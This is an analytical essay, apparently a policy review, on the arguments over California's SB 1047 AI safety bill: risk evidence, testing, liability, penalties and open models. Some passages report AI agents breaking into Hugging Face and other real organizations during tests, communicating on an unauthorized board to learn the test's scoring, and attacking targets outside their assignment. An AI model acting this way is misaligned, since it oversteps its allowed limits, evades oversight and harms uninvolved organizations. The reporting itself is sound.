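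Supporters of the bill had not supplied the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues cited no study for their claim that the risks were probable and relied instead on their standing as experts. In *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to place in Fortune, Bengio wrote of "foreseeable risks" and, like Marcus, compared AI with industries that already face safety rules, such as drugs and food. The comparison is weaker than it looks on this question, because regulators in those industries could point to people already killed by bad drugs and food.

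A better reply is that researchers in 2024 could test hardly any models that the bill would have regulated. Assembly committee staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day fell well short of its computing threshold. Evidence from existing models was therefore bound to be indirect, and the main disagreement was over what to do until better evidence was available. Waiting is sensible if the first warning is likely to be a minor incident. Lofgren assumed that it would be, or at least did not argue the point. Bengio assumed the opposite for open models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

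### Present harms first

Lofgren doubted the risk of catastrophe and listed harms that the bill ignored: misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Li had made the same complaint about bias and deepfakes, and Ng told Fortune that he would love to see rules against deepfake pornography. At its strongest, the argument is that legislators have limited time and little technical expertise, and a long statute about hypothetical disasters uses up both while people whom AI already harms wait.

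Lofgren's own source supports some of her list well. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, that the harm was "clear" and "demonstrated", and that defenses looked hard. But disinformation was one of six topics on which they judged the existing research incomplete. The June issue of The Batch in which Ng attacked the bill also reported that OpenAI had found five influence campaigns using its models, and that the company said they had failed to reach a mass audience. Lofgren counted misinformation as a demonstrated harm and mass casualties as a hypothetical one. There was more evidence for misinformation, but it mainly showed that people had tried to use AI to spread it. Applying a consistent test would have meant asking how much AI had added to each risk.

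Wiener replied that other bills on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI-made revenge porn were already moving through the legislature, and that "you can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). This answers the objection unless SB 1047 was crowding out the other bills, and no opponent in the corpus showed that it was. Newsom signed new laws against sexual deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

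In his op-ed, Bengio argued for the bill by citing an open image generator that people were using "at a massive scale" to generate child sexual abuse material. This violated its developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model. He reasoned that California should not wait to see what happens with much more capable models. The example shows that terms of use don't prevent misuse and that a release can't be undone, but not that a later model will be able to help make a weapon, which was the part Lofgren doubted.

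The August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. On August 19, she and Eshoo wrote to Speaker Rivas, accepting that malicious actors can abuse open-source development but still objecting that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse".

### What has happened since

Lofgren fairly described the evidence as it stood in August 2024. Since then, the evidence on biological weapons has developed quite differently from the evidence on models acting outside their instructions.

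In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user, and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its own safety framework. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is what the rating means. On 7 August 2024, Bengio and colleagues had predicted that the case for the bill would become more evident within a year. OpenAI's decision came just before that year ended and partly supported their prediction, because a leading developer was now acting as though the danger might be real, though without proof that it was.

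The most direct test supported Lofgren's position. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the whole sequence, against about five without it (6.6 percent). With so few finishers, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It rules out the idea that the mid-2025 models it used turned most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out smaller effects. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

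Groups other than novices also matter. Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat it. Still, this mixed evidence is the kind that Lofgren said was missing.

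The record has changed more on autonomous action. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software and was one of the three organizations behind the 2024 comments that Mozilla introduced. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (July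 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests".

"As of now theoretical" no longer describes models that leave the bounds of a test and attack a real company, even if, as far as the investigators could tell, none of the agents set out to hurt anyone and a badly built test is partly a human mistake. LeCun's forecast has held up poorly too. The employees he accused of having a distorted view had warned about cyberattacks, and under two years later a leading developer's agents were carrying one out by accident. The science-fiction label is still in use. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), published on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, reports Jensen Huang's warning to the Trump administration not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy. His main concern was that overreaction would slow the adoption of AI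 and weaken America's competitive position. That is a reason to dislike the policies, but it doesn't bear on whether the fears are correct.

No event reported by early October 2026 has met the bill's definition of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest, under the category for models that act with limited human oversight. The conduct seems to qualify, since a person who deliberately broke into a company's systems would be committing a serious crime, but the harm falls short because nobody has reported deaths or damage anywhere near $500 million. The bill's ban on dangerous use would not have applied either, because it did not cover evaluations. The duties that might have mattered were to secure the model and to be able to shut it down, both of which began before training.

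Attacks on infrastructure are harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led its issue of 1 September 2026 with the headline "AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure". The Center's sister organization sponsored SB 1047, so the Center has an interest in the question. AI assistance would have met the bill's definition only if it amounted to precise instructions and the attack did harm on the scale the bill required.

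## Was the science too immature to write into law?

A critic could accept that AI might one day cause a catastrophe and still object that nobody in 2024 knew how to test a model for the danger. Opponents put this measurement objection in several ways, but the underlying argument is roughly this:

1. SB 1047 required developers to judge whether a model could cause a critical harm, and barred them from releasing it if an unreasonable risk remained.
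2. Scientists had not agreed on any test for such a risk.
3. A developer therefore could not know whether it had complied, and neither an auditor nor a court could find out.
4. The legislature should wait until scientists have developed the tests.

Almost nobody disputed that the tests were immature. Even Brookings, in an article that mostly criticized the opponents, acknowledged that it is hard to get a frontier model to show everything it can do and that the industry was still learning how. The two sides disagreed about how heavily the bill relied on those tests and whether poor tests were a reason to wait.

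### Forecasts, tests and audits

The University of California researchers put the objection most strongly. In the passages that CalChamber published, they criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". But forecasting and assessment are different activities. A forecaster estimates how likely a model, perhaps one that nobody has trained yet, is to contribute to a disaster. A tester assessing a capability gives a finished model a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and sees whether it succeeds. Other people can repeat such a test, even if they disagree about what the result implies.

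"Unscientific" fits the forecasting better, and early drafts of the bill relied on it heavily. Under the April text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer could claim the limited duty exemption before training if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer therefore had to predict the test scores of a model that did not yet exist. A developer without the exemption had to name tests whose results would "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for changes that other people might make after training. Probably no one in 2024 could have designed such a test, so the AI Alliance had some reason to call that draft's requirements "technically infeasible". The exemption was gone by the time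 the researchers' statement came out in August.

In the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that developers lacked the standardized evaluations they would need to "confirm with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. Read literally, this describes the easier task. Testers can confirm that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, or to do a harmless equivalent. They can't easily confirm that a model is unable to, because a better prompt or an extra tool may bring out an ability they missed. The bill also didn't require confidence. Brookings made this point against Caltech researchers who had called the task "virtually impossible", noting that the bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance".

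In their letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and pointed to disagreements within the field. As a "major example", they wrote that statistical analysis had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" in language models, abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In the paper they cited, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers, and that models improve gradually when scored on a smoother scale. This is a fair criticism of some measurements, but it doesn't help the case against forecasting, because gradual improvement is easier to predict than sudden jumps.

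Lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz argued that without standardized metrics and benchmarks for AI safety, audits would be difficult for both auditors and companies. They also predicted that officers who had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of possible harms would list every risk their lawyers could think of, so the state would learn little from the certificates. They cited research on financial disclosure, which found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

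Later amendments dealt with only part of this. Removing the perjury clause gave officers less reason to list everything, but starting mandatory audits earlier left less time to write the missing benchmarks. An auditor could still have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol, but would have found it much harder to judge whether the protocol was any good.

### The guidance that "does not yet exist"

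Lofgren also claimed that the bill required firms to adhere to voluntary guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her letter and repeated the sentence in a slightly different order that makes it read as if NIST did not yet exist. Because the Chamber repeated her claim, the two texts count as one source for it.

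The part of the claim about adherence depends on the draft, and "adhere" was probably too strong by the time Lofgren used it. The April text told developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's, so "adhere" would have been a fair description in the spring. Under the final text, developers only had to consider such guidance. Supporters replied to House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require adherence. Wiener didn't contest the word when he answered Lofgren on 11 August. He wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill was "referring to" standards from NIST and industry so that its requirements could change as the field did.

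Lofgren was right that the guidance did not exist if she meant finished guidance on the dangers the bill covered, but wrong if she meant guidance in general. NIST had already published a general framework for managing AI risks, which Lofgren and Eshoo themselves listed on 19 August among the milestones their own legislation had produced. In July, NIST had also published a profile of generative AI that identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern, and a detailed draft on managing the misuse of the most capable models. Wiener cited the profile and the draft but conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance.

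NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) raises a different worry about NIST. The venture capitalists noted that the agency was working on testing guidelines for large models, and feared that a California law would cause confusion about which standards applied. The two complaints are in tension, because the more closely the bill tied developers to NIST's guidance, the less likely they were to face two sets of standards.

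The gap in safety standards may also have been closing. CalChamber, one of the bill's leading opponents, referred in its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to safety standards that NIST's AI Safety Institute had "just released", and said it was open to a bill or executive order that built on them.

### Does not knowing favor waiting?

A lack of tests, like the lack of evidence that Lofgren cited, is no sign that the risk is low. The measurement objection is therefore a reason for a legislature to wait only if waiting does less harm than acting.

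Suppose, for illustration, that the bill cost developers $50 million a year and halved the yearly chance of a disaster. If the disaster would do $500 million of damage, the bill would pay for itself only if the yearly chance without it were above 20 percent. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, a chance above 0.1 percent would be enough. Few supporters would have claimed a chance as high as 20 percent, but no measurement could settle whether it was above or below 0.1 percent. Whether the bill was worth its cost would have depended on how bad a disaster the legislature had in mind and how much the bill would have reduced the risk, and the state of AI testing doesn't determine either.

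Wiener answered that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear. This overstates Lofgren's request for standardized evaluations and more study. But she didn't specify in either of her letters how good the evaluations would have to be, so a legislator who agreed with her would not have known when to take the bill up again.

The argument that poor tests made the duty unworkable is also weaker than it looks. In Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of the companies that would have had to run the tests called it "feasible and appropriate" to check whether the most powerful models can cause severe harms. Wiener and Marcus also pointed to the promises developers had made at the White House and in Seoul. Those promises are good evidence that companies could run tests, but not that the tests were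 accurate enough to justify a fine, since a company might willingly run a rough test if the result had no consequences.

Much of that worry depends on the legal standard. Under "reasonable care", a court would have asked whether a careful developer would have relied on the test, even if the test gave the wrong answer. Developers would still have faced uncertainty, since they might not have learned whether their testing was good enough until the Attorney General sued. I think the measurement objection was strong against the April draft, which required developers to exclude dangerous capabilities, and much weaker against the text that reached Newsom.

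### Evidence first, or rules that produce it

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers at ten institutions, including Bommasani, Arora and Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which set out what a legislature might do in the meantime. The paper used the debate over SB 1047 as an example of a field that could not agree on its evidence, but it did not advise Newsom to sign or veto the bill, so it is not part of the corpus.

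Their main rule was that "highly committal" policy should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The measurement objection also depends on this premise, but they offered no evidence for it. Nor did they define "highly committal". SB 1047 contained both a ban on releasing a model, which presumably qualifies, and a duty to publish a safety protocol, which presumably doesn't.

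The rest of the proposal gives less support to opponents who wanted to put the bill aside. Bommasani and colleagues expected "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, including laboratory tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biochemical weapons. They asked what developers should have to report, giving model theft, unauthorized access and the accidental release of model weights as examples. The April draft of SB 1047 had listed all three as reportable safety incidents.

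They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible events, such as a model showing a particular capability, to the policies that should follow. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still agree on what to do if a model passed a certain test. A legislature that adopted such a blueprint would be waiting for a specific event, and Lofgren's letters had not named one. Somebody would still have to watch for that event, and the companies hold most of the relevant information.

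After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to study this, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom asked for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The group's final report, released on 17 June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify" without endorsing a particular bill. Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents.

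Disclosure rules avoid much of the measurement problem. A court doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to tell whether the company published its test results, and outsiders who can read the results can criticize the tests and improve them. But a company discloses only the tests it chose to run, and disclosure doesn't stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

The working group also wrote that evidence of weapons risks from novices using AI, and of loss of control, had grown even since its draft in March. Wiener's office quoted this passage in support of SB 53. The laboratory trial published the following February found no clear benefit to novices, which is a reason for caution about the claim on weapons.

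Legislators came close to accepting Andreessen Horowitz's point about audits. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed annual outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

### Testing in 2026

Evaluators have far better tests than they had in 2024, but some can't reliably measure the newest models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By May it had estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that measurements above 16 hours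 are unreliable with its current tasks. In a June post, METR described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

Time horizons show how the kind of test SB 1047 needed can fail, though they don't measure danger and so could not have served as that test. When the tasks are too easy, evaluators learn only the minimum a model can do, which is enough to raise an alarm but not to certify that the model is safe.

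Tests of specific dangers have produced clearer comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (The Next Web, September 2026). Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could reasonably conclude from these results that Astra needs closer control than Sol, but nobody can convert the 29.2 percent into a probability of $500 million in damage.

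Developers have had to decide without that probability. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework (Reuters, "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", August 2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, and on 1 September it classified Astra as critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, much as the April draft of SB 1047 would have required. But OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, can change it, and faces no state penalty for misjudging it.

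Outside auditors still have no agreed standards. In its analysis of a later bill, SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that California law did not require independent audits of AI. The bill would create a state commission to write standards and procedures for auditors.

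## Would developers have been liable for what others did with their models?

Many opponents worried less about tests and audits than about what would happen if somebody misused a model and the state went looking for a company to blame. Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", as Silicon Republic reported. Opponents who agreed with that principle made four different claims about the bill, and often ran them together:

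- developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator, 21 June);
- developers had to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models (the think-tank coalition, by early June);
- the bill created new civil liability (Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August);
- the law should govern the uses of AI and leave the models alone (Andrew Ng, from June).

An opponent could be wrong about jail and still be right about civil suits.

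### Jail and perjury

Y Combinator complained in a letter that a penalty for perjury meant AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The penalty applied to the annual certificate of compliance, which a senior executive had to sign. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath, or in a document that carries the same penalty. Legislators amended the bill the day before the letter came out, but the perjury clause was in both versions.

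An executive could have gone to jail, but only for lying. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that wrong predictions and harm done by a model are not perjury either. Brookings quotes the California rule, under which the defendant must have stated that something was true while knowing it was false. An executive who signed an honest certificate and failed to foresee a terrorist's use of the model would not have committed perjury.

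The early June text, as printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also explicitly protected honest mistakes. A company that wrongly claimed the limited duty exemption in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. For civil purposes only, however, a company could not rely on the exemption if it had overlooked a risk that a comparable developer or a recognized testing body had already identified.

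Some opponents described the perjury risk more accurately. In a Q&A with its general partner Anjney Midha, Andreessen Horowitz warned that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state agency could go to jail for perjury. Ng accepted that intent mattered, writing in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that one way to avoid a conviction was to rely on expert advice, which would show "no intent to lie". He objected that the duties were too unclear for anyone to know what they were certifying. *Block SB 1047*, a post on From the New World, quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the perjury clauses could cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for jail. The committee evidently thought convictions were possible, but it was estimating the cost of jailing people who lied.

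Andreessen Horowitz made the best version of the argument in its letter of 2 August. Its lawyers conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about intent, but objected to what executives would have to swear to. A certificate would have to assess the harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them. Because these are forecasts, the lawyers feared that an executive who left out a dire but unlikely outcome could be prosecuted if it happened.

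Suppose an engineer warns the chief technology officer that a model might help someone attack a power grid. The officer thinks the chance is tiny and leaves it out of the certificate, and a year later someone uses the model in such an attack. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer believed the certificate was false when signing it, but would now have the engineer's warning as evidence. The officer should win that case, though it might still take years and a lot of money. Brookings reports a similar worry about ambitious prosecutors, but notes that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them.

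The lawyers overstated one point. They wrote that software developers had never before had to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". This fairly described the certificate for the limited duty exemption, which a company filed before training, but legislators had abolished that exemption in June. Under the June text, the first certificate was due within 30 days after release, and the final text has a similar deadline. The final text also dropped the perjury clause. Brookings says that ordinary civil liability for lying to the government replaced it, and doubts that the change made much practical difference.

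### A guarantee against misuse

The coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics claimed that the limited duty exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". By then the exemption was optional, and its standard was lower than a guarantee. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, and defined that phrase as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". The signers may have read a slightly earlier text without that definition, but "guarantee" would still be an odd reading of "reasonable assurance".

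Opponents had a better case in the spring. The coalition's complaint suits the bill's draft from that time better than the one it was addressing. The version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed tested whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. In early April, CalChamber (2024) called the certainty this required "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The word "reasonably" softened the test, but excluding a possibility is still close to proving a negative.

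Some supporters of the bill also doubted that a developer could take responsibility for what other people made from its model. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until somebody fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee, who strongly supported the bill, wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited leaked figures, which they thought roughly right, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behavior begins to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one 65-millionth as many. Somebody else could therefore change a model's behavior with far less training than would have shifted responsibility to them. The committee's remedy was to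 let the state adjust the threshold from 2027, which would have left the original developer responsible in the meantime.

The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" dealt with much of this, because it made the developer's conduct the test. A company might run every test its competitors run, add some of its own, find nothing, and release a model that somebody then uses in an attack. Under the older wording, the state could argue that the company's protocol had never justified enough confidence, but under the newer wording it would have to argue that a careful company would have acted differently. The change also answered Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the older phrase was vague, since courts have interpreted "reasonable care" for centuries. Brookings thought the new standard was probably less demanding and expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the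 legal environment".

### New liability, and the old kind

Wiener told the two firms that they had no reason to fear the bill's liability, because tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already covers AI. Anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, however small, in California and in most if not all other states. Only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, and only over the largest models, so Wiener called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what already existed.

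Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers replied that existing liability was more limited than he suggested. Most people use software under a contract with its developer, and the lawyers cited a 2022 California case, *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, to show that such a contract can rule out a negligence claim for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury or property damage. The rule could protect a developer from a claim by a customer that lost sales when a model failed. It offers much less protection against claims over the harms the bill addressed, since people hurt by a chemical weapon have suffered bodily injury and probably never signed a contract with the developer.

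The final text of the bill, which the California Legislature passed in August, would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to users in exchange for access. A company therefore could not have used its terms of service to pass this liability for misuse on to customers.

The lawyers were right that the bill created new liability, even if it was narrower than tort liability, because it applied in addition to tort law. The final text made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and left existing remedies in place. It also let the state act against conduct that gives a private plaintiff no claim. A person cannot sue a company for negligence merely because it has a poor safety plan, and the lawyers noted that even strict product liability begins only when a company sells or distributes a defective product. Under the June text, the state could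 have sought a penalty for a missing protocol before anyone was hurt.

Wiener wrongly wrote in his letter that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text did not require a catastrophe. Courts could order a shutdown, or the deletion of a model, in response to harm of any size or an imminent risk to public safety, and could impose civil penalties without any harm. Goldman repeated Wiener's statement in Fortune two weeks later without comparing it with the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers did not point out the mistake, though they had good reason to. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made a similar claim, giving mass casualties or $500 million in damage as the first condition for financial responsibility. Even the final text allowed penalties for a violation that caused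 any death, bodily injury or damage to property.

No known draft of SB 1047 made developers automatically liable for crimes committed with their models, although CalChamber had complained, in a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, of liability "automatically defaulting to the developer". Suppose that a criminal group uses a covered model to attack a water utility and does $600 million of damage. To win a penalty under the final text, the state would have had to show that the developer broke one of its own duties, perhaps by skipping tests or leaving out safeguards that its competitors used, and that the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. The utility could sue the developer for negligence whether or not the bill became law. It is less certain that the utility would win, since neither Wiener nor the lawyers cited a case in which a court had decided whether an AI developer must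 pay for a stranger's crime.

One sentence of the final text gives some support to CalChamber's complaint. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and did not mention care. A court could have applied it to a company that had tested thoroughly and missed the danger, or could have decided that a risk is unreasonable only if a careful company would have noticed it.

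Opponents also gave examples that the bill did not cover. *Block SB 1047* described a model that writes a simple introductory email, to which a criminal adds a link to malicious software, and concluded that the developer would be liable. By early June at the latest, the bill counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and anyone can write an introductory email. The final text also excluded harm done by a combination of software if the model had not materially contributed to it.

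Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers also argued that the bill was unnecessary because the harms it covered were already crimes, citing federal laws against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but don't require a developer to check whether its product would help one, and someone planning a mass killing may not be deterred by a prison sentence. Governments often punish a harm and also require precautions against it. The United States, for example, punishes people who make biological weapons and regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The argument is weakest for the bill's category of harm by models acting with little human oversight, because there may be no attacker to prosecute.

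### The penalties

The lawyers called the bill's penalties "massive". The final text capped them at 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. A newly trained covered model had to have a computing cost of more than $100 million, so its caps would have been more than $10 million and $30 million. For a model with $1 billion of computing, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. If a court imposed the maximum each time, a company would have paid the model's whole computing cost by its fourth violation.

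The base used to calculate the penalty cap changed. In the June committee analysis, it was the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor", which could include data and other expenses as well as computing. CalChamber quoted similar wording in April. The final text counted only the computing used in training, at average cloud prices, and Andreessen Horowitz was already describing the base that way in August. If a company spent $100 million on computing and $20 million on data, the cap for a first violation would have been $12 million under the June wording and $10 million under the final text.

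Ten million dollars is a lot for a startup but little compared with a disaster that does $500 million of damage. The state could also have sought compensatory and punitive damages. The final text did not cap these, so they were probably the larger financial threat to a developer.

### Regulating the blender

Ng's objection applied whatever the size of the penalties. In The Batch, he called it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate AI technology instead of AI applications. He explained in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that a technology is a tool that people can apply in many ways, while an application is a particular product that meets a particular need. In an op-ed for TIME, he gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor.

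He argued, roughly, that harm usually comes from a particular use, that the company behind a general-purpose tool cannot control how people use it, and that the law should therefore place duties on whoever builds or runs the application. He added that no AI company can guarantee that nobody will ever use its technology for nefarious purposes. He was right, but like the coalition, he was objecting to a requirement that the bill did not contain. The early June text did require safeguards to "prevent an individual" from using a model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, which is probably the wording that alarmed him, but those safeguards only had to be "reasonable".

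Ng's approach is better for many harms. Whether a model that ranks job applicants discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and the employer is easy to find and regulate. Ng's approach is much harder to apply to deliberate attacks. The "application" then belongs to a criminal, who will not register it or have it inspected, so a rule for applications would amount to the criminal laws that Andreessen Horowitz cited. The motor is also a poor comparison for some of the dangers in the bill, because someone with a motor still has to design the bomb, while a model that gives precise instructions for a cyberattack has done part of the design.

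The developer often also runs the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so a law regulating uses would apply to it anyway. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no customer had misused them, so Y Combinator's principle that the abuser should answer for the abuse does not help to decide who was responsible.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic, a developer that the bill would have covered, took a different position on liability. In its July letter, headed "Support If Amended", it asked legislators to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. In a passage that a forum commenter quoted in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, Anthropic argued that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and the industry was still working out the best precautions, so the state should hold companies responsible "for causing actual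 catastrophes" instead of choosing the precautions. The commenter wondered whether the document was genuine, but in August Anthropic referred to its "Support if Amended" letter.

Anthropic's position was close to the reverse of Y Combinator's. It accepted that a developer should pay if its model caused a disaster, and objected mainly to officials telling developers how to prevent one. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for the best safeguards, and it knows its own models better than a state agency does. Anthropic also shared some of the opponents' doubts about timing. According to Goldman, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June podcast that the bill's regulation was too early.

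Deterrence also has weaknesses. A company that underestimates the danger will not take enough care, however large the penalty. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Penalties of 10 or 30 percent of computing costs would have been a mild deterrent for a company with billions in revenue. Payment after mass casualties is also a poor substitute for prevention, which is why the bill's drafters had wanted to enforce some duties before any harm occurred.

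Legislators adopted part of Anthropic's proposal in August by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company valued that the amended bill tied safety protocols to liability, because this would push companies to deal with foreseeable risks in advance. It was still uneasy that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for private auditors.

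In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) also pointed out that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill through injunctions, "including before any harm has occurred". It considered this much narrower than the earlier powers but "still a vector for overreach". Brookings wrote a month later that the state could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, and credited the change to Anthropic's request. Anthropic's reading was more accurate, since the final text attached no such condition to injunctions. The company also had smaller complaints about the short deadline for reporting incidents, the duty on cloud providers to identify their customers, and whistleblower protections it thought too broad.

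## Would the bill have stopped the release of open models?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, cut off anyone who seems to be planning an attack, and repair a safeguard that fails. It loses this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the files and run or alter them in private. SB 1047 imposed the same duties whether or not a developer published the weights. Some opponents feared that developers would have to be able to switch off models that strangers had downloaded, and others feared that developers would stop publishing weights. The first fear depended on the wording of one definition and was mostly mistaken by the summer, but the second had some basis in every draft.

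### The kill switch

The AI Alliance objected that developers would have to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, even though they no longer control copies that others have downloaded. It asked how anyone could build such a switch for open models. The AI Alliance later said it had raised this objection in May 2024. The objection was fair then, because the bill as introduced covered copies in a person's custody, control or possession without making clear that the person had to be the developer.

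By 5 June legislators had limited the rule to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They had also excluded models obtained under a license that the licensor did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately. This was a roundabout description of an open license, which a publisher grants to everybody on the same terms. CalChamber called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and later that month legislators adopted a shorter definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping any of the following:

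- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Wiener wrote on 1 July that the rule "only applies to models within the control of the developer". Lawyers for Andreessen Horowitz replied that this was inaccurate, because the rule mentioned control only in its last item. They read it as requiring a developer to be able to stop every copy of a covered model, including copies on strangers' computers.

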